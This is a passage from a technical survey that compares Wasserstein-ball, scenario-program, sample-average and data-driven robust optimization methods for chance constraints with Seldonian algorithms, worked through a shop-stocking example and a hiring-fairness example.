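with NSF counted as acceptable. This is the nested guarantee from earlier, and it is Seldonian with g(θ) = V(θ) − α. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the same argument for expected costs. They treat the training set as a random object and bound the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the value that their program reports.

The bound holds for every θ at once, as in Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour's method, so the algorithm can use all the data to choose its solution and needs no separate safety test.

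The argument isn't limited to chance constraints. In the hiring example, the error of a line, θ₁X + θ₂ − Y, is a linear function of score and aptitude. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the worst-case average of such a function over a Wasserstein ball as its sample average plus r times the length of its gradient. Suppose the company builds one ball for each group, with radii r_A and r_B, and each ball misses the true distribution with probability at most δ/2. Its robust constraint is then

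|d̂(θ)| + (r_A + r_B)√(θ₁² + 1) ≤ 0.1

where d̂ is the difference between the groups' average errors in the sample. A line that satisfies this has |d(θ)| ≤ 0.1 with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the company doesn't know either distribution. But the radii have to be small. For a line with slope 1 and d̂ = 0, each can be at most about 0.035.

### What the radius depends on

No finite radius works for every distribution, so the planner must first rule out those with extreme tails. Suppose demand is ten billion units on one day in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 days will almost certainly not include such a day, yet the true distribution is at least about 100,000 units away from the sample in Wasserstein distance.

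The standard assumption is that, for some a > 1, the expected value of exp(‖W‖ᵃ) is a finite number A. Guo states the resulting radius, based on a bound by Fournier and Guillin, as

r = (ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2))

once N is large enough to make r at most 1. Here m is the number of random quantities, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on a, A and m. To calculate r, the planner therefore has to know a and at least an upper limit on A, neither of which a sample can establish on its own.

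The dimension m, the number of random quantities, matters as much as the tails. Halving the radius takes four times as much data when m is 1, but 1,024 times as much when m is 10, as for a workshop with ten products.

Even in one dimension, a certified radius can be very conservative. Suppose the shop knows that demand is always between 0 and 200. The Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions is then the area between their cumulative distribution functions. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the largest vertical gap between these functions is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) with probability 1 − δ, so the radius 200 × √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) is valid. With 1,000 days of records and δ = 0.05, the radius is 8.6 units. Dividing by α = 0.05 gives 172, which makes the formula's stock level higher than the 200 units the shop could ever sell, so the shop might as well hold 200.

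If demand is roughly normal, the distance between the sample and the true distribution averages about 0.8 units. The certified radius is about ten times as large because it has to work for every distribution on the interval. Even a radius of 0.8 would add nearly 16 units to the average of the highest demands.

Because this problem is one-dimensional, the shop can use a method that requires much less stock. If it stocks the 39th largest of its 1,000 recorded demands, its true risk of running out is at most 5% with probability at least 95%, for any continuous distribution. With normal demand, that is about 135 units. The Wasserstein ball requires much more stock because it covers every feature of the distribution, while the shop needs only one quantile.

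*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of correction in general. Conformal prediction, like the shop's order statistic, raises the quantile level, while the Wasserstein method adds a margin to the value. Both can give the nested guarantee, but the level correction has a closed form that works for any distribution, whereas the certified radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution. The level correction can overshoot when few samples lie near the target quantile, and a well-chosen radius may do better in that case. The Wasserstein guarantee also covers every other distribution in the ball, which may be useful if demand changes later.

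### Tuning the radius

Many planners don't use a certified radius. Küçükyavuz and Jiang call the theoretical guidance conservative and report that people instead set the radius by cross-validation and out-of-sample tests. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) derives a radius with a finite-sample guarantee, warns that this "may be overly conservative in practice", and then treats the radii for the cost and the constraint as tuning parameters.

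Choosing the ball's radius by cross-validation weakens the formal guarantee. Cross-validation selects a radius that performs well on the available data, so there is no longer a proof that the ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ. The resulting solution may still satisfy the chance constraint, even if the ball does not contain the true distribution. A planner who wants a guarantee can apply a Seldonian safety test to that solution. The guarantee then comes from the test, and the robust program only supplies the candidate.

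Researchers have recently tried to make the sets smaller or fit them better to the problem. Guo uses one predictive model to set the centre of the ball and another to set its radius, then calibrates the radius. In experiments on stock problems and portfolios, the learned sets sometimes improved reliability, but they didn't consistently have smaller radii or lead to better decisions. The calibration ensures coverage only on average over calibration sets.

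Long and colleagues cite a more promising result by Gao, who proved finite-sample guarantees for many learning problems without the exponential growth in data requirements. These guarantees cover only the losses in a particular problem, so the radius doesn't have to be large enough to capture the whole distribution. Another option is to exclude implausible distributions. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) considers only mixtures of normal distributions. This rules out the two-value distributions that make moment sets so conservative, but the planner has to assume that the true distribution is such a mixture.

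### Which problems a computer can solve

Worst-case averages over a Wasserstein ball are often easy to compute. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that many of them reduce to convex programs, and some to linear ones. Chance constraints are harder because they lack this convexity.

Chen and colleagues give an exact mixed-integer program for single linear constraints, and for joint constraints in which the random quantities don't multiply the decisions. The program has one binary variable for each of the N data points, and the rest of it is linear if distance is measured in a suitable way. An ordinary chance constraint applied to the same sample also needs N binary variables, so the robust version adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints.

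Such programs can still be slow to solve. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe resource planning problems with just 100 data points and random quantities that multiply the decisions. With the original formulation, solvers either failed or stopped with gaps of 40–80% between the best solution found and the best bound. Ho-Nguyen and co-authors strengthened the formulation, and solvers then either finished or stopped with gaps below 15%.

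The alternatives to solving the exact program are convex approximations based on CVaR or on splitting the risk between constraints. Chen and colleagues show that both can give much worse solutions than the exact program and that neither is always better than the other. Researchers are still working on how to compute solutions. *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs* (2026) replaces the non-convex problem with a series of convex ones. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) extends the deterministic reformulation to standard quadratic problems, which can be non-convex even without uncertainty.

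### Does the user have to know the set?

One objection to robust chance constraints is that they only replace a known distribution with a known set of distributions. This is true of Erdoğan and Iyengar's original method, in which the planner supplies the set's centre and radius, and of moment sets when the planner simply assumes the mean and covariance.

Data-driven methods use a sample to construct the set of distributions for which the constraint must hold. When that set is a Wasserstein ball, the data determine its centre, and its radius shrinks as the sample grows. But the planner still has to know a larger class that contains the true distribution, such as all distributions with a particular limit on their tails. If that limit is wrong, the radius may be too small for the guarantee to hold.

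A Seldonian algorithm may need a similar assumption. The known range that NDLR requires also specifies a class of distributions. The tail condition is arguably the better assumption in the hiring example, because normally distributed scores satisfy it (e.g. with a = 1.5).

For a chance constraint, however, the Seldonian safety test assumes less. On each held-out day, the shop either runs out or doesn't, so the test averages zeros and ones, whose range is known no matter how large demand can get.

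## Can a sample stand in for the distribution?

A Wasserstein ball is a set of plausible distributions built from the shop's sales records. A simpler method puts the records directly into the optimization problem and requires a solution that works for every record.

### The scenario program

A scenario program replaces the chance constraint with N ordinary constraints, one for each sampled value of W:

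minimize f(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to g(θ, Wᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

If f and Θ are convex and g is convex in θ for every W, this is an ordinary convex program, which a solver can usually handle even when the chance-constrained program is intractable. But the solution θ_N depends on the sample, so its violation probability V(θ_N) is random, and an unlucky sample can produce a solution that fails far too often. The planner needs to know how large N must be for V(θ_N) to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. (Papers on scenario programs usually write ε for α and β for δ.)

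Nemirovski and Shapiro credit the first answers to de Farias and Van Roy, who studied linear programs, and to Calafiore and Campi. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) covered all convex problems by counting support constraints, the constraints whose removal changes the solution. A convex program with n decision variables has at most n support constraints, however many constraints it has.

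Suppose someone draws N + 1 samples, sets one aside at random and solves the program with the other N. If the missing sample is not a support constraint of the full program, the solution is the same without it and still satisfies it. The solution can therefore violate the missing sample only if that sample is one of the n or fewer support constraints, which has a probability of at most n/(N + 1). The average of V(θ_N) over samples is therefore also at most n/(N + 1). By Markov's inequality, N ≥ n/(αδ) − 1 samples are enough for the guarantee.

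That number can be enormous. With 200 variables and α = δ = 0.01, it is almost two million. A later result by the same authors, which Nemirovski and Shapiro quote, is

N ≥ (2n/α) ln(12/α) + (2/α) ln(2/δ) + 2n

This gives 285,063 samples in the same case, and Nemirovski and Shapiro concluded that the method was difficult to apply even to medium-size problems.

Two years later, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), proved a much sharper bound:

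Pr(V(θ_N) > α) ≤ Σ (N choose i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than n of the N samples land in a region of probability α. The planner looks for the smallest N that makes this probability at most δ. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives the condition N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/δ) + n), which is easier to use but requires more samples.

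| Bound, for n = 200 and α = δ = 0.01 | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| From the average of V, 2005 | 1,999,999 |
| Formula quoted in 2006 | 285,063 |
| Explicit condition, 2009 | 40,922 |
| Binomial sum, 2008 | about 23,400 |

No bound that depends only on N, n and α can improve on the binomial sum for all convex problems, because it is exact for some of them. (The sum has to start at i = 0. A review by Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, starts it at 1 in two formulas, which for n = 1 would promise certainty from a single sample.)

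### Where the binomial sum comes from

Take a problem that always has exactly n support constraints. A particular group of n samples supports the solution exactly when the solution computed from those n alone also satisfies the other N − n. If that solution has violation probability v, the others all comply with probability (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ⁿ. There are (N choose n) possible groups, all equally likely, and exactly one of them supports the solution. Therefore

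(N choose n) × E[(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ⁿ] = 1 for every N ≥ n

The only distribution of v that satisfies all these equations is Pr(v ≤ x) = xⁿ, which doesn't depend on the objective, the constraint or the distribution of W. Integrating (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ⁿ over this distribution from v = α to 1, and multiplying by the number of groups, gives the binomial sum.

When a problem has fewer than n support constraints, Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball around it, large enough to touch n constraints, and shift the constraints slightly at random to break ties. A ball violates constraints at least as often as its centre does, so the binomial sum is still an upper bound.

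The proof shows why a scenario program doesn't need a separate test set. At most n samples determine the solution, and the other samples serve as a test that the solution has passed.

### Fifty-nine days of sales

The shop's only decision is how much to stock, and the scenario solution is the highest demand on record. The risk of running out exceeds 5% only if every recorded demand was below the true 95th percentile. For any continuous distribution, the probability of this over N independent days is 0.95ᴺ. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, 59 independent days are enough for 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%. If demand comes in whole units, the probability that the risk exceeds 5% is no higher.

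Unlike the normal tolerance bound, this rule doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, but it requires the shop to hold extra stock. If demand is normal, the highest of 59 demands averages about 146 units, compared with about 141 for the tolerance bound from 50 days of records and 132.9 for a shop that knows the distribution.

The required number of samples grows slowly as the desired confidence rises. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in ten billion raises the requirement from 59 days to 449. Lowering the risk level α has a much larger effect, because the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/α. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most one in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 days of records, or 820 years. Nemirovski says that this growth can't be improved in general. Nemirovski and Shapiro mention a modified method whose sample size grows much more slowly as α shrinks,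 but it requires W to have a known, convenient distribution, such as a normal one, so it can't help a shop that has only its records.

### Using real data as the sample

Many users of scenario programs know the distribution and draw the samples by computer, because a scenario program is easier to solve than the original problem. For instance, Campi and colleagues designed a controller for a system with uncertain parameters by simulating 5,206 versions of the system. With three decision variables, that was enough for α = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

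The bound is the same for every distribution, so, as Calafiore and Campi point out, it still applies when the distribution is unknown and the samples are observations. Geng and Xie focus on this case and argue that probability distributions "exist only in our imagination" while data exist in reality.

When the samples are sales records, δ is a probability over the training data, as in a Seldonian constraint, and not over computer draws. A scenario program then gives a Seldonian algorithm for g(θ) = V(θ) − α:

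1. If the binomial sum for the available N is above δ, return No Solution Found (NSF).
2. Otherwise, solve the scenario program. Return its solution if it has one, and NSF if it doesn't.

Campi and Garatti extend their theorem to samples for which the program has no solution. The probability that a solution exists and has V(θ_N) > α is still at most the binomial sum, so if NSF counts as acceptable, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

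This argument assumes that the problem is convex and that the data are i.i.d. samples from the distribution in which the solution will be used. It assumes nothing about the tails or range of W, and it uses all the data to choose the solution.

The guarantee covers only the optimum, though. Nemirovski notes that, in some problems, other solutions that satisfy all N constraints violate the chance constraint however large N is. An engineer who stops the solver early, or chooses another feasible solution for practical reasons, loses the guarantee but can still test that solution on held-out data, since such a test works for any candidate.

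### Discarding samples, and the link to conformal prediction

More data makes a scenario solution more cautious. If demand is normally distributed and a shop stocks for the busiest of 1,000 sampled days, it holds about 165 units on average, and its average risk of running out is only 0.1%. A shop that accepts a 5% risk would rather ignore some of its busiest days and stock less.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the exact result for a problem like the shop's. If it discards the r highest demands and stocks the highest that remains,

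Pr(V(θ) ≤ α) = 1 − Σ (N choose i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r

With 1,000 records and r = 38, the probability is just above 95%. This is the rule from the previous section, where the shop stocks the 39th largest demand, or about 135 units.

With n variables, the sum runs to r + n − 1, and an older bound also multiplies it by (r + n − 1 choose r), which can be very large. For problems with exactly n support constraints, the planner can avoid this extra factor by discarding all n support samples at once, solving again, and repeating until r samples have been removed. In either case, the planner has to choose r before seeing the data. O'Sullivan and colleagues criticize an earlier paper for choosing r afterwards. A shop that looks at its records and then drops three days as freak events can't use the formula with r = 3.

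The same formula appears in conformal prediction, which limits the next prediction error by choosing a high-ranking past error, just as the stock is set by choosing a high-ranking demand. But the basic form of conformal prediction controls only the average risk over data sets, which is (r + 1)/(N + 1). By that standard, 19 days of records are enough for a 5% risk, because stocking the highest of 19 demands has an average risk of 1/20. Yet for 38% of possible 19-day records, the risk is above 5%, so the basic method doesn't give a Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.05. A stricter form, which O'Sullivan and colleagues call calibration conditional, does give that guarantee by setting the rank from the binomial sum.

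*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a later paper with nearly the same title, extends the connection to general methods that discard samples, including those common in controller design. It calls this contribution "primarily interpretive", so it doesn't offer planners a tighter bound.

### Why the hiring example doesn't fit

A stock level either covers a given day's demand or doesn't, but a single applicant can't satisfy or violate the hiring requirement, because d(θ) is the difference between two averages.

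The closest scenario program would sample pairs of applicants, one from each group, and require the difference Z between the line's two prediction errors to be within 0.1 of zero for every pair. A line with slope 1 is perfectly fair by the company's measure (d = 0), but its Z has a standard deviation of √2, and only about 5.6% of pairs meet the condition. No line meets it for more than about 6.5% of pairs. After a few pairs the program almost certainly has no solution, and the company gets NSF.

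A scenario program can show how far off the company's predictions for individual applicants are likely to be. Campi and Garatti consider the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains every point in a scatter plot. Its three variables are its width and the slope and intercept of its centre line. With 1,650 points, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution with probability 1 − 10⁻⁵. With the company's 1,000 past applicants, that probability is about 99.7%. This doesn't show whether the predictions are fair, because a wide strip can contain nearly everyone while its centre line is systematically too low for group A and too high for group B.

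### Allowing some samples to fail

Sample average approximation replaces the probability in the chance constraint with the fraction of samples that violate it:

(number of samples with g(θ, Wᵢ) > 0) / N ≤ α′

Setting α′ = 0 gives the constraints of a scenario program, while setting α′ = α gives the plug-in approach again, whose solution typically violates the true constraint about half the time. Geng and Xie credit the general theory to Luedtke and Ahmed (2008) and to Pagnoncelli and co-authors (2009). Pagnoncelli and co-authors studied when the approximate solutions converge to the true optimum, but convergence isn't enough for a Seldonian guarantee because solutions can violate the true constraint as they converge. To address this, Luedtke and Ahmed impose a stricter risk level, α′ < α, on the sample.

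If Θ is finite, Hoeffding's inequality shows how large the sample must be. Take a solution with V(θ) > α. The probability that at most a fraction α′ of the samples violate its constraint is at most exp(−2N(α − α′)²). By Boole's inequality, the probability that any unacceptable solution passes is at most |Θ| times that. It is no more than δ if

N ≥ ln(|Θ|/δ) / (2(α − α′)²)

Suppose the shop considers every whole number of units from 0 to 200, so |Θ| = 201. With α = 0.05, α′ = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, it needs 6,640 days of records.

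The formula requires far more data than this problem needs. Stocking the 39th largest of 1,000 demands is also a sample average approximation, with α′ = 0.038, and for that α′ the formula would require about 28,800 days. The formula allows for 201 separate chances of a mistake, but the stock levels fall into a single order, like the slopes in the hiring example, so there is only one such chance.

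The formula is more useful for problems without such an order, because it doesn't need convexity and the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of solutions. A planner with 50 yes-or-no decisions has 2⁵⁰ possible plans, about a million billion, but needs only about 30,100 samples at the same risk levels. The guarantee also covers every plan that passes, so the planner can choose one that isn't optimal.

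Finding the best plan is harder, because the program again needs a yes-or-no variable for each sample. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe speeding up the search by adding constraints that follow from the original ones. For example, if a shop with several products may ignore k samples, its stock of each product must be at least the (k + 1)th largest recorded demand for that product. This rules out many combinations before the search begins.

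### Constraints on averages

The same argument works when the constraint limits an expected value, and this brings the hiring example within reach. Suppose the company accepts only lines whose estimated |d| is at most 0.1 − τ, where τ is a safety margin, and picks the one with the smallest squared error. If the differences Z have a range of R and the company has N pairs of applicants, Hoeffding's and Boole's inequalities give

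N ≥ R² ln(|Θ|/δ) / (2τ²)

With that many pairs, the company gets an unacceptable line with probability at most δ. If no line passes, the company gets NSF. This procedure is a Seldonian algorithm for the original hiring constraint, and it uses the same records to choose and check the line.

With R = 6, τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a single line requires about 21,600 pairs, and a choice among 101 slopes requires about 54,800. Nine exam scores with ten possible weights each would produce a billion candidates, which require about 170,800 pairs. So the company needs about eight times as much data for a billion candidates as for one. It also has to know R, as in NDLR's safety test.

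### Infinitely many solutions

If the company allows every possible slope, |Θ| is infinite and the formulas above are useless. But a finite sample can't distinguish between most of the solutions. In a chance-constrained problem, each solution divides the samples into those where it satisfies the constraint and those where it violates it, and only the number of different divisions matters.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, v, is the largest number of samples that the solutions in Θ can divide in every conceivable way. For the shop it is 1, because no stock level covers the larger of two demands but not the smaller. The solutions can divide N samples in at most about (eN/v)ᵛ ways, which for large N is far below the 2ᴺ conceivable ways. The shop's stock levels divide 1,000 different demands in only 1,001 ways. In the proof, a term of order v ln N replaces ln |Θ|. When the solution has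 to satisfy every sample, the number of samples required grows roughly as (v ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ))/α.

De Farias and Van Roy's bound for linear programs uses the VC dimension. Calafiore and Campi avoided it because it is often hard to calculate and can be infinite even for a convex problem, in which case the theory gives no bound. They acknowledge that the VC approach has an advantage in some settings, because it covers all feasible solutions and not just the optimum.

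Similar results exist for averages, and the hiring example shows how they can work. A line's estimated d is θ₁ times the gap between the groups' average scores, minus the gap between their average aptitudes. If those two gaps in the sample are close to their true values, the estimate is close to the true d for every line with a moderate slope, even though there are infinitely many such lines.

### Problems that aren't convex

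A non-convex program with n variables can have far more than n support constraints, so the binomial bound doesn't apply. VC bounds may still apply, but *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) notes that they usually require many samples and lead to conservative solutions.

The alternative, known as "wait and judge", is to solve the program first and then count the samples its solution depends on. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed this approach for decision problems in general, including ones that don't involve optimization. Garatti and Campi's *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2025) shows that the method's main results hold without convexity.

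A support list is a list of samples that would produce the same solution on its own, and would not if any sample were missing. The complexity s is the length of the shortest support list. With probability at least 1 − δ, V(θ_N) is at most ε(s), where ε(k) = 1 − t and t solves

(δ/N) Σ (m choose k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = (N choose k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from m = k to N − 1

Solving this for 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05 gives:

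| Complexity s | Upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 30 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 7.3% |

*On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) also derives intervals for the violation probability, centred on s/N. A solution that depends on ten of 1,000 samples therefore has an estimated violation probability of 1%, and the upper bound of 2.2% allows for sampling error.

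A planner can turn this into a Seldonian algorithm by returning the solution if ε(s) ≤ α and NSF otherwise. The algorithm returns an unacceptable solution only if V(θ_N) is above ε(s), which happens with probability at most δ. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.05, it can return any solution whose complexity is at most about 30.

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) describes three practical difficulties. The bound applies to the optimal solution, which may be hard to find in a non-convex problem. Finding a support list may mean removing samples one at a time and re-solving the program each time. Finally, s can be as large as N, which makes the bound 100%, so in general no sample size chosen in advance is sure to be enough.

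They avoid all three when the uncertain quantity stands alone on one side of each requirement, as demand does for the shop. Suppose the shop sells two products and its supplier delivers only full pallets, which makes the problem non-convex. For each product, only the day with the highest recorded demand limits the choice of stock, so the complexity is at most 2 and the shop can use the binomial bound with n = 2. It needs 93 days of records for 95% confidence that it will cover both demands with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds for any plan that covers all the recorded demands, even if the solver hasn't found the cheapest one. Gallo and colleagues tested the method on deciding which power stations to run, using real Spanish electricity demand. Their bounds were only slightly more conservative than those from the general theory and took much less computing.

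For convex problems, the *Scen-Opt* (2026) toolbox solves a scenario program and uses the complexity of the solution to compute an upper bound on the risk. Some of the theory behind such tools assumes that each sample has only one support list. This assumption can easily fail for a shop that counts demand in whole units, because if two days share the highest demand, either one is a support list by itself. Upper bounds like those in the table still hold when there are such ties, but *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026), which bounds several risks of one decision together, relies on the assumption and leaves removing it to future work.

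*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) also bounds the risk of breaking a condition that the program never imposed. Suppose the shop stocks the highest of 1,000 recorded demands and later wants to know how often it will end the day with fewer than 20 units left. It counts the support sample and every other recorded day that would have left fewer than 20 units. If the count is ten, the table gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the true probability, with 95% confidence and no new data.

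This allows a planner to solve an easier convex problem and then check the solution against the actual non-convex requirement. The original program must still satisfy consistency conditions. In particular, adding a sample that the current solution already satisfies must leave the solution unchanged, and adding one that it violates must change it. Ordinary least squares doesn't meet these conditions in the hiring example, because nearly every new applicant shifts the line a little, including those whose aptitude it predicted well.

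## Which variant of chance-constrained programming comes closest to the Seldonian guarantee?

Thomas and colleagues give two answers that are hard to reconcile. In their discussion of chance constraints, they write that they know of no variant that can handle the hiring example. Later in the same supplement, they list data-driven robust optimization, a close relative of the ambiguous chance constraint, among existing Seldonian algorithms.

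The 2017 preprint calls chance-constrained programs "limited" to problems the user already knows a lot about, but the 2019 supplement calls them "mostly limited" to such problems and says that "the majority" of the algorithms need a known distribution. Both make the same claim about the hiring example.

The hiring example has the convex objective, convex feasible set and specific class of distributions, such as the normal, that these variants tend to assume, according to the paper. The mean squared error is convex in the slope and intercept, the safe set is the strip of slopes between 0.95 and 1.05, and scores and aptitudes are normal within each group. These assumptions therefore don't explain why the example should be out of reach. The obstacle is the same one that ruled out the scenario program: a chance constraint applies to single outcomes, while d(θ) is a difference between two averages.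 Whether the claim holds depends mainly on whether any related method could constrain an average, and on when that method appeared.

### Data-driven robust optimization

Robust optimization requires a solution to work for every value of W in an uncertainty set 𝒰. The planner traditionally chose that set by judgement and general assumptions. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, build it from data with a statistical test. For the workshop, whose workload Wᵀθ must fit into b hours, the method has three steps:

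1. Choose a test and collect every distribution that it doesn't reject at level δ. This collection, 𝒫, contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the test's own assumptions hold.
2. For each plan θ, find an upper bound on the (1 − α) quantile of the workload under the worst distribution in 𝒫. The bound must be convex in θ and must double when θ doubles.
3. Find the convex set 𝒰 for which the largest workload over all W in 𝒰 equals that bound.

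The workshop then solves an ordinary robust program over 𝒰. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every plan that satisfies the robust constraint has V(θ) ≤ α. This is the nested guarantee again, and it covers all plans at once, as it does with a Wasserstein ball. (Bertsimas and colleagues write ε for α and α for δ.)

Bertsimas and colleagues point out that 𝒰 can give a 95% guarantee while containing less than 95% of the possible values of W. Suppose the workshop makes ten products with independent normal hours per unit. An ellipsoid that extends 1.645 standard deviations from the mean in every direction gives exactly the normal-case constraint from earlier, so it protects any single plan with probability 95%, yet it contains only about 1.2% of the distribution. The chosen plan still meets the constraint for most values of W outside the ellipsoid, because they are extreme in directions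 that don't matter for that plan.

For linear requirements, the method of Bertsimas and colleagues has an advantage over scenario programs. Its uncertainty sets shrink as data accumulate, whereas a scenario program's implied set grows towards the whole range of W, because the program protects against every recorded value and everything between them. The method also works with fewer observations than a scenario program needs for its guarantee.

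This variant applies to a narrower range of problems. The requirement g(θ, W) must be concave in W, meaning that its graph curves downwards or is straight. Linear requirements qualify, but the largest of several linear functions usually doesn't, so the planner must split a joint constraint into separate ones that share the risk α. Adjusting the split after seeing the data may void the guarantee, unless the collection 𝒫 is the same for every α. All but one of the proposed sets meet that condition.

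Each test also has its own assumptions. Some require a known list of possible values, and others require independent components or a known range. The simplest set uses a binomial test for quantiles to put separate limits on each component of W, and doesn't require the components to be independent or the distribution to have a particular shape. For the shop, with α = δ = 0.05, the upper limit is the highest recorded demand once there are 72 days of records. It takes 72 days rather than 59 because the test uses half of δ for a lower limit, which the shop doesn't need. With fewer days, the method uses a known maximum for demand. For ten products it needs 1,196 days, because it also divides α and δ among the products.

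Bertsimas and colleagues compared their sets on an invented market of ten independent assets. All had a mean return of 0% and a standard deviation of 1%, but some had rare, large losses. They set α = δ = 10%, drew 500 returns, and calculated the true return that each portfolio would fall below only 10% of the time. The averages over 100 repetitions were:

| Method | Return in the worst 10% of cases |
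|---|---|
| Set based on mean and covariance | −0.40% |
| Set based on averages of many one-sided deviations | −0.41% |
| Scenario method that may discard samples | −0.54% |
| Separate limits for each asset | −1.10% |

The last method put all the money into one asset because separate limits don't account for the benefit of diversifying. The first did best, though its guarantee was loose. On one data set it guaranteed a return of only −1.13%, while the portfolio's true figure was −0.42%. The comparison shows which methods earn more, but not how often each guarantee fails.

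The two best sets also rely on an approximation. The strict version of the mean-and-covariance set uses an inequality that holds for every distribution confined to a ball of known size. In an example with 500 observations, this inequality allowed the estimated mean to be off by 1.71. Bertsimas and colleagues replaced it with the bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the data, and the allowance fell to 0.11. A similar strict method by Delage and Ye gave no usable limits even with 50,000 observations. But the bootstrap is guaranteed to be valid only as the sample size approaches infinity, so these sets are quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 definitions. The binomial limits, which came last, are strictly Seldonian.

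A planner may also want to try several sets and keep the best. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that picking the set with the best objective value on the same data used to build the sets can make failure much more likely than δ. They suggest building the sets on half of the data and using the other half to choose the one with the best solution. They argue that because the halves are independent, the chosen set still fails with probability at most δ.

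If the second half of the data is used to choose among ten sets, the probability of ending up with a failed one can be as high as 10δ. A set that fails is usually too small, which makes its solution less conservative, and that solution may well look best on the second half. The second half would be more useful for testing the chosen solution than for choosing it.

### Choosing a solution, then validating it

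Suppose the shop chooses a stock level by any method, using only its older records. It then counts how many of N fresh days would have exhausted that stock. The stock passes if the count is at most k, the largest number for which the binomial sum from the previous section, taken from i = 0 to k, is at most δ. That sum is the probability of k or fewer shortages when the true risk is exactly α, so an unacceptable stock passes with probability at most δ. With α = δ = 0.05 and 59 fresh days, k is zero, so the stock passes if none of the 59 demands exceeds it. If the stock fails, the procedure returns No Solution Found (NSF).

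This is a Seldonian algorithm with g(θ) = V(θ) − α. The older records are D₁, the fresh ones are D₂, and the count is the safety test. The scenario program also needs 59 days, but it requires the stock to be the solution of a convex program, and this algorithm doesn't. The binomial test needs far fewer fresh days without a shortage than Hoeffding's inequality, which would need 600.

However, a small test rejects many good solutions. For example, a stock of 140 has a true risk of about 2.3%, well within the limit, but its chance of passing depends heavily on the number of fresh days.

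| Fresh days | Shortages allowed | Chance that a stock of 140 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 26% |
| 208 | 5 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 38 | over 99% |

Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-Based Robust Optimization*, validate an uncertainty set instead of a solution. They use the first part of the data to choose the shape of the set, such as an ellipsoid or a collection of boxes. For each observation in the second part, they calculate how large the set would have to be to include it. They then rank these sizes and choose one near the top, so that the set contains at least 1 − α of the distribution with confidence 1 − δ. If it does, any solution that satisfies the constraint for every point in the set also satisfies the chance constraint.

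The second part needs the same 59 observations at the 5% levels, however many decisions or random quantities there are, which is a great advantage over scenario programs with hundreds of variables. But the set now has to contain 95% of the distribution, a requirement that data-driven robust optimization avoids. In the workshop with ten products, an ellipsoid containing 95% of the distribution extends 4.28 standard deviations from the mean, but any single plan requires only 1.645, so the safety margin would be 2.6 times as large as necessary. Hong, Huang and Lam describe ways to reduce this excess while keeping the guarantee.

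Validating a finished solution avoids it and leaves the planner free to use any solver. That freedom is useful because chance-constrained programs are hard to solve. Geng and Xie cite a proof by Ahmed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed factor of the best objective value. Planners therefore often depend on rules of thumb, which can supply a candidate to validate just as an exact solver can.

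### Was there a variant that could handle the hiring example?

An expected-value constraint, which limits the average of some quantity, can express |d(θ)| ≤ 0.1 directly. The binomial test and the learned set cannot, because both count how often individual outcomes break a requirement.

Let one draw of the uncertain parameter be a pair of applicants, one from each group, and let Z be the difference between their prediction errors. The company's requirement is then E[Z] ≤ 0.1 and E[−Z] ≤ 0.1. *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs* (Wang and Ahmed, 2008) studies programs with this kind of constraint when only samples are available. It analyses how quickly the sample version converges to the true one and proposes a statistical check of the sample version's solutions. Adding a margin for sampling error and the option of returning NSF gives the Seldonian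 algorithm for averages described in the previous section. The main ingredients were therefore published 11 years before the *Science* paper.

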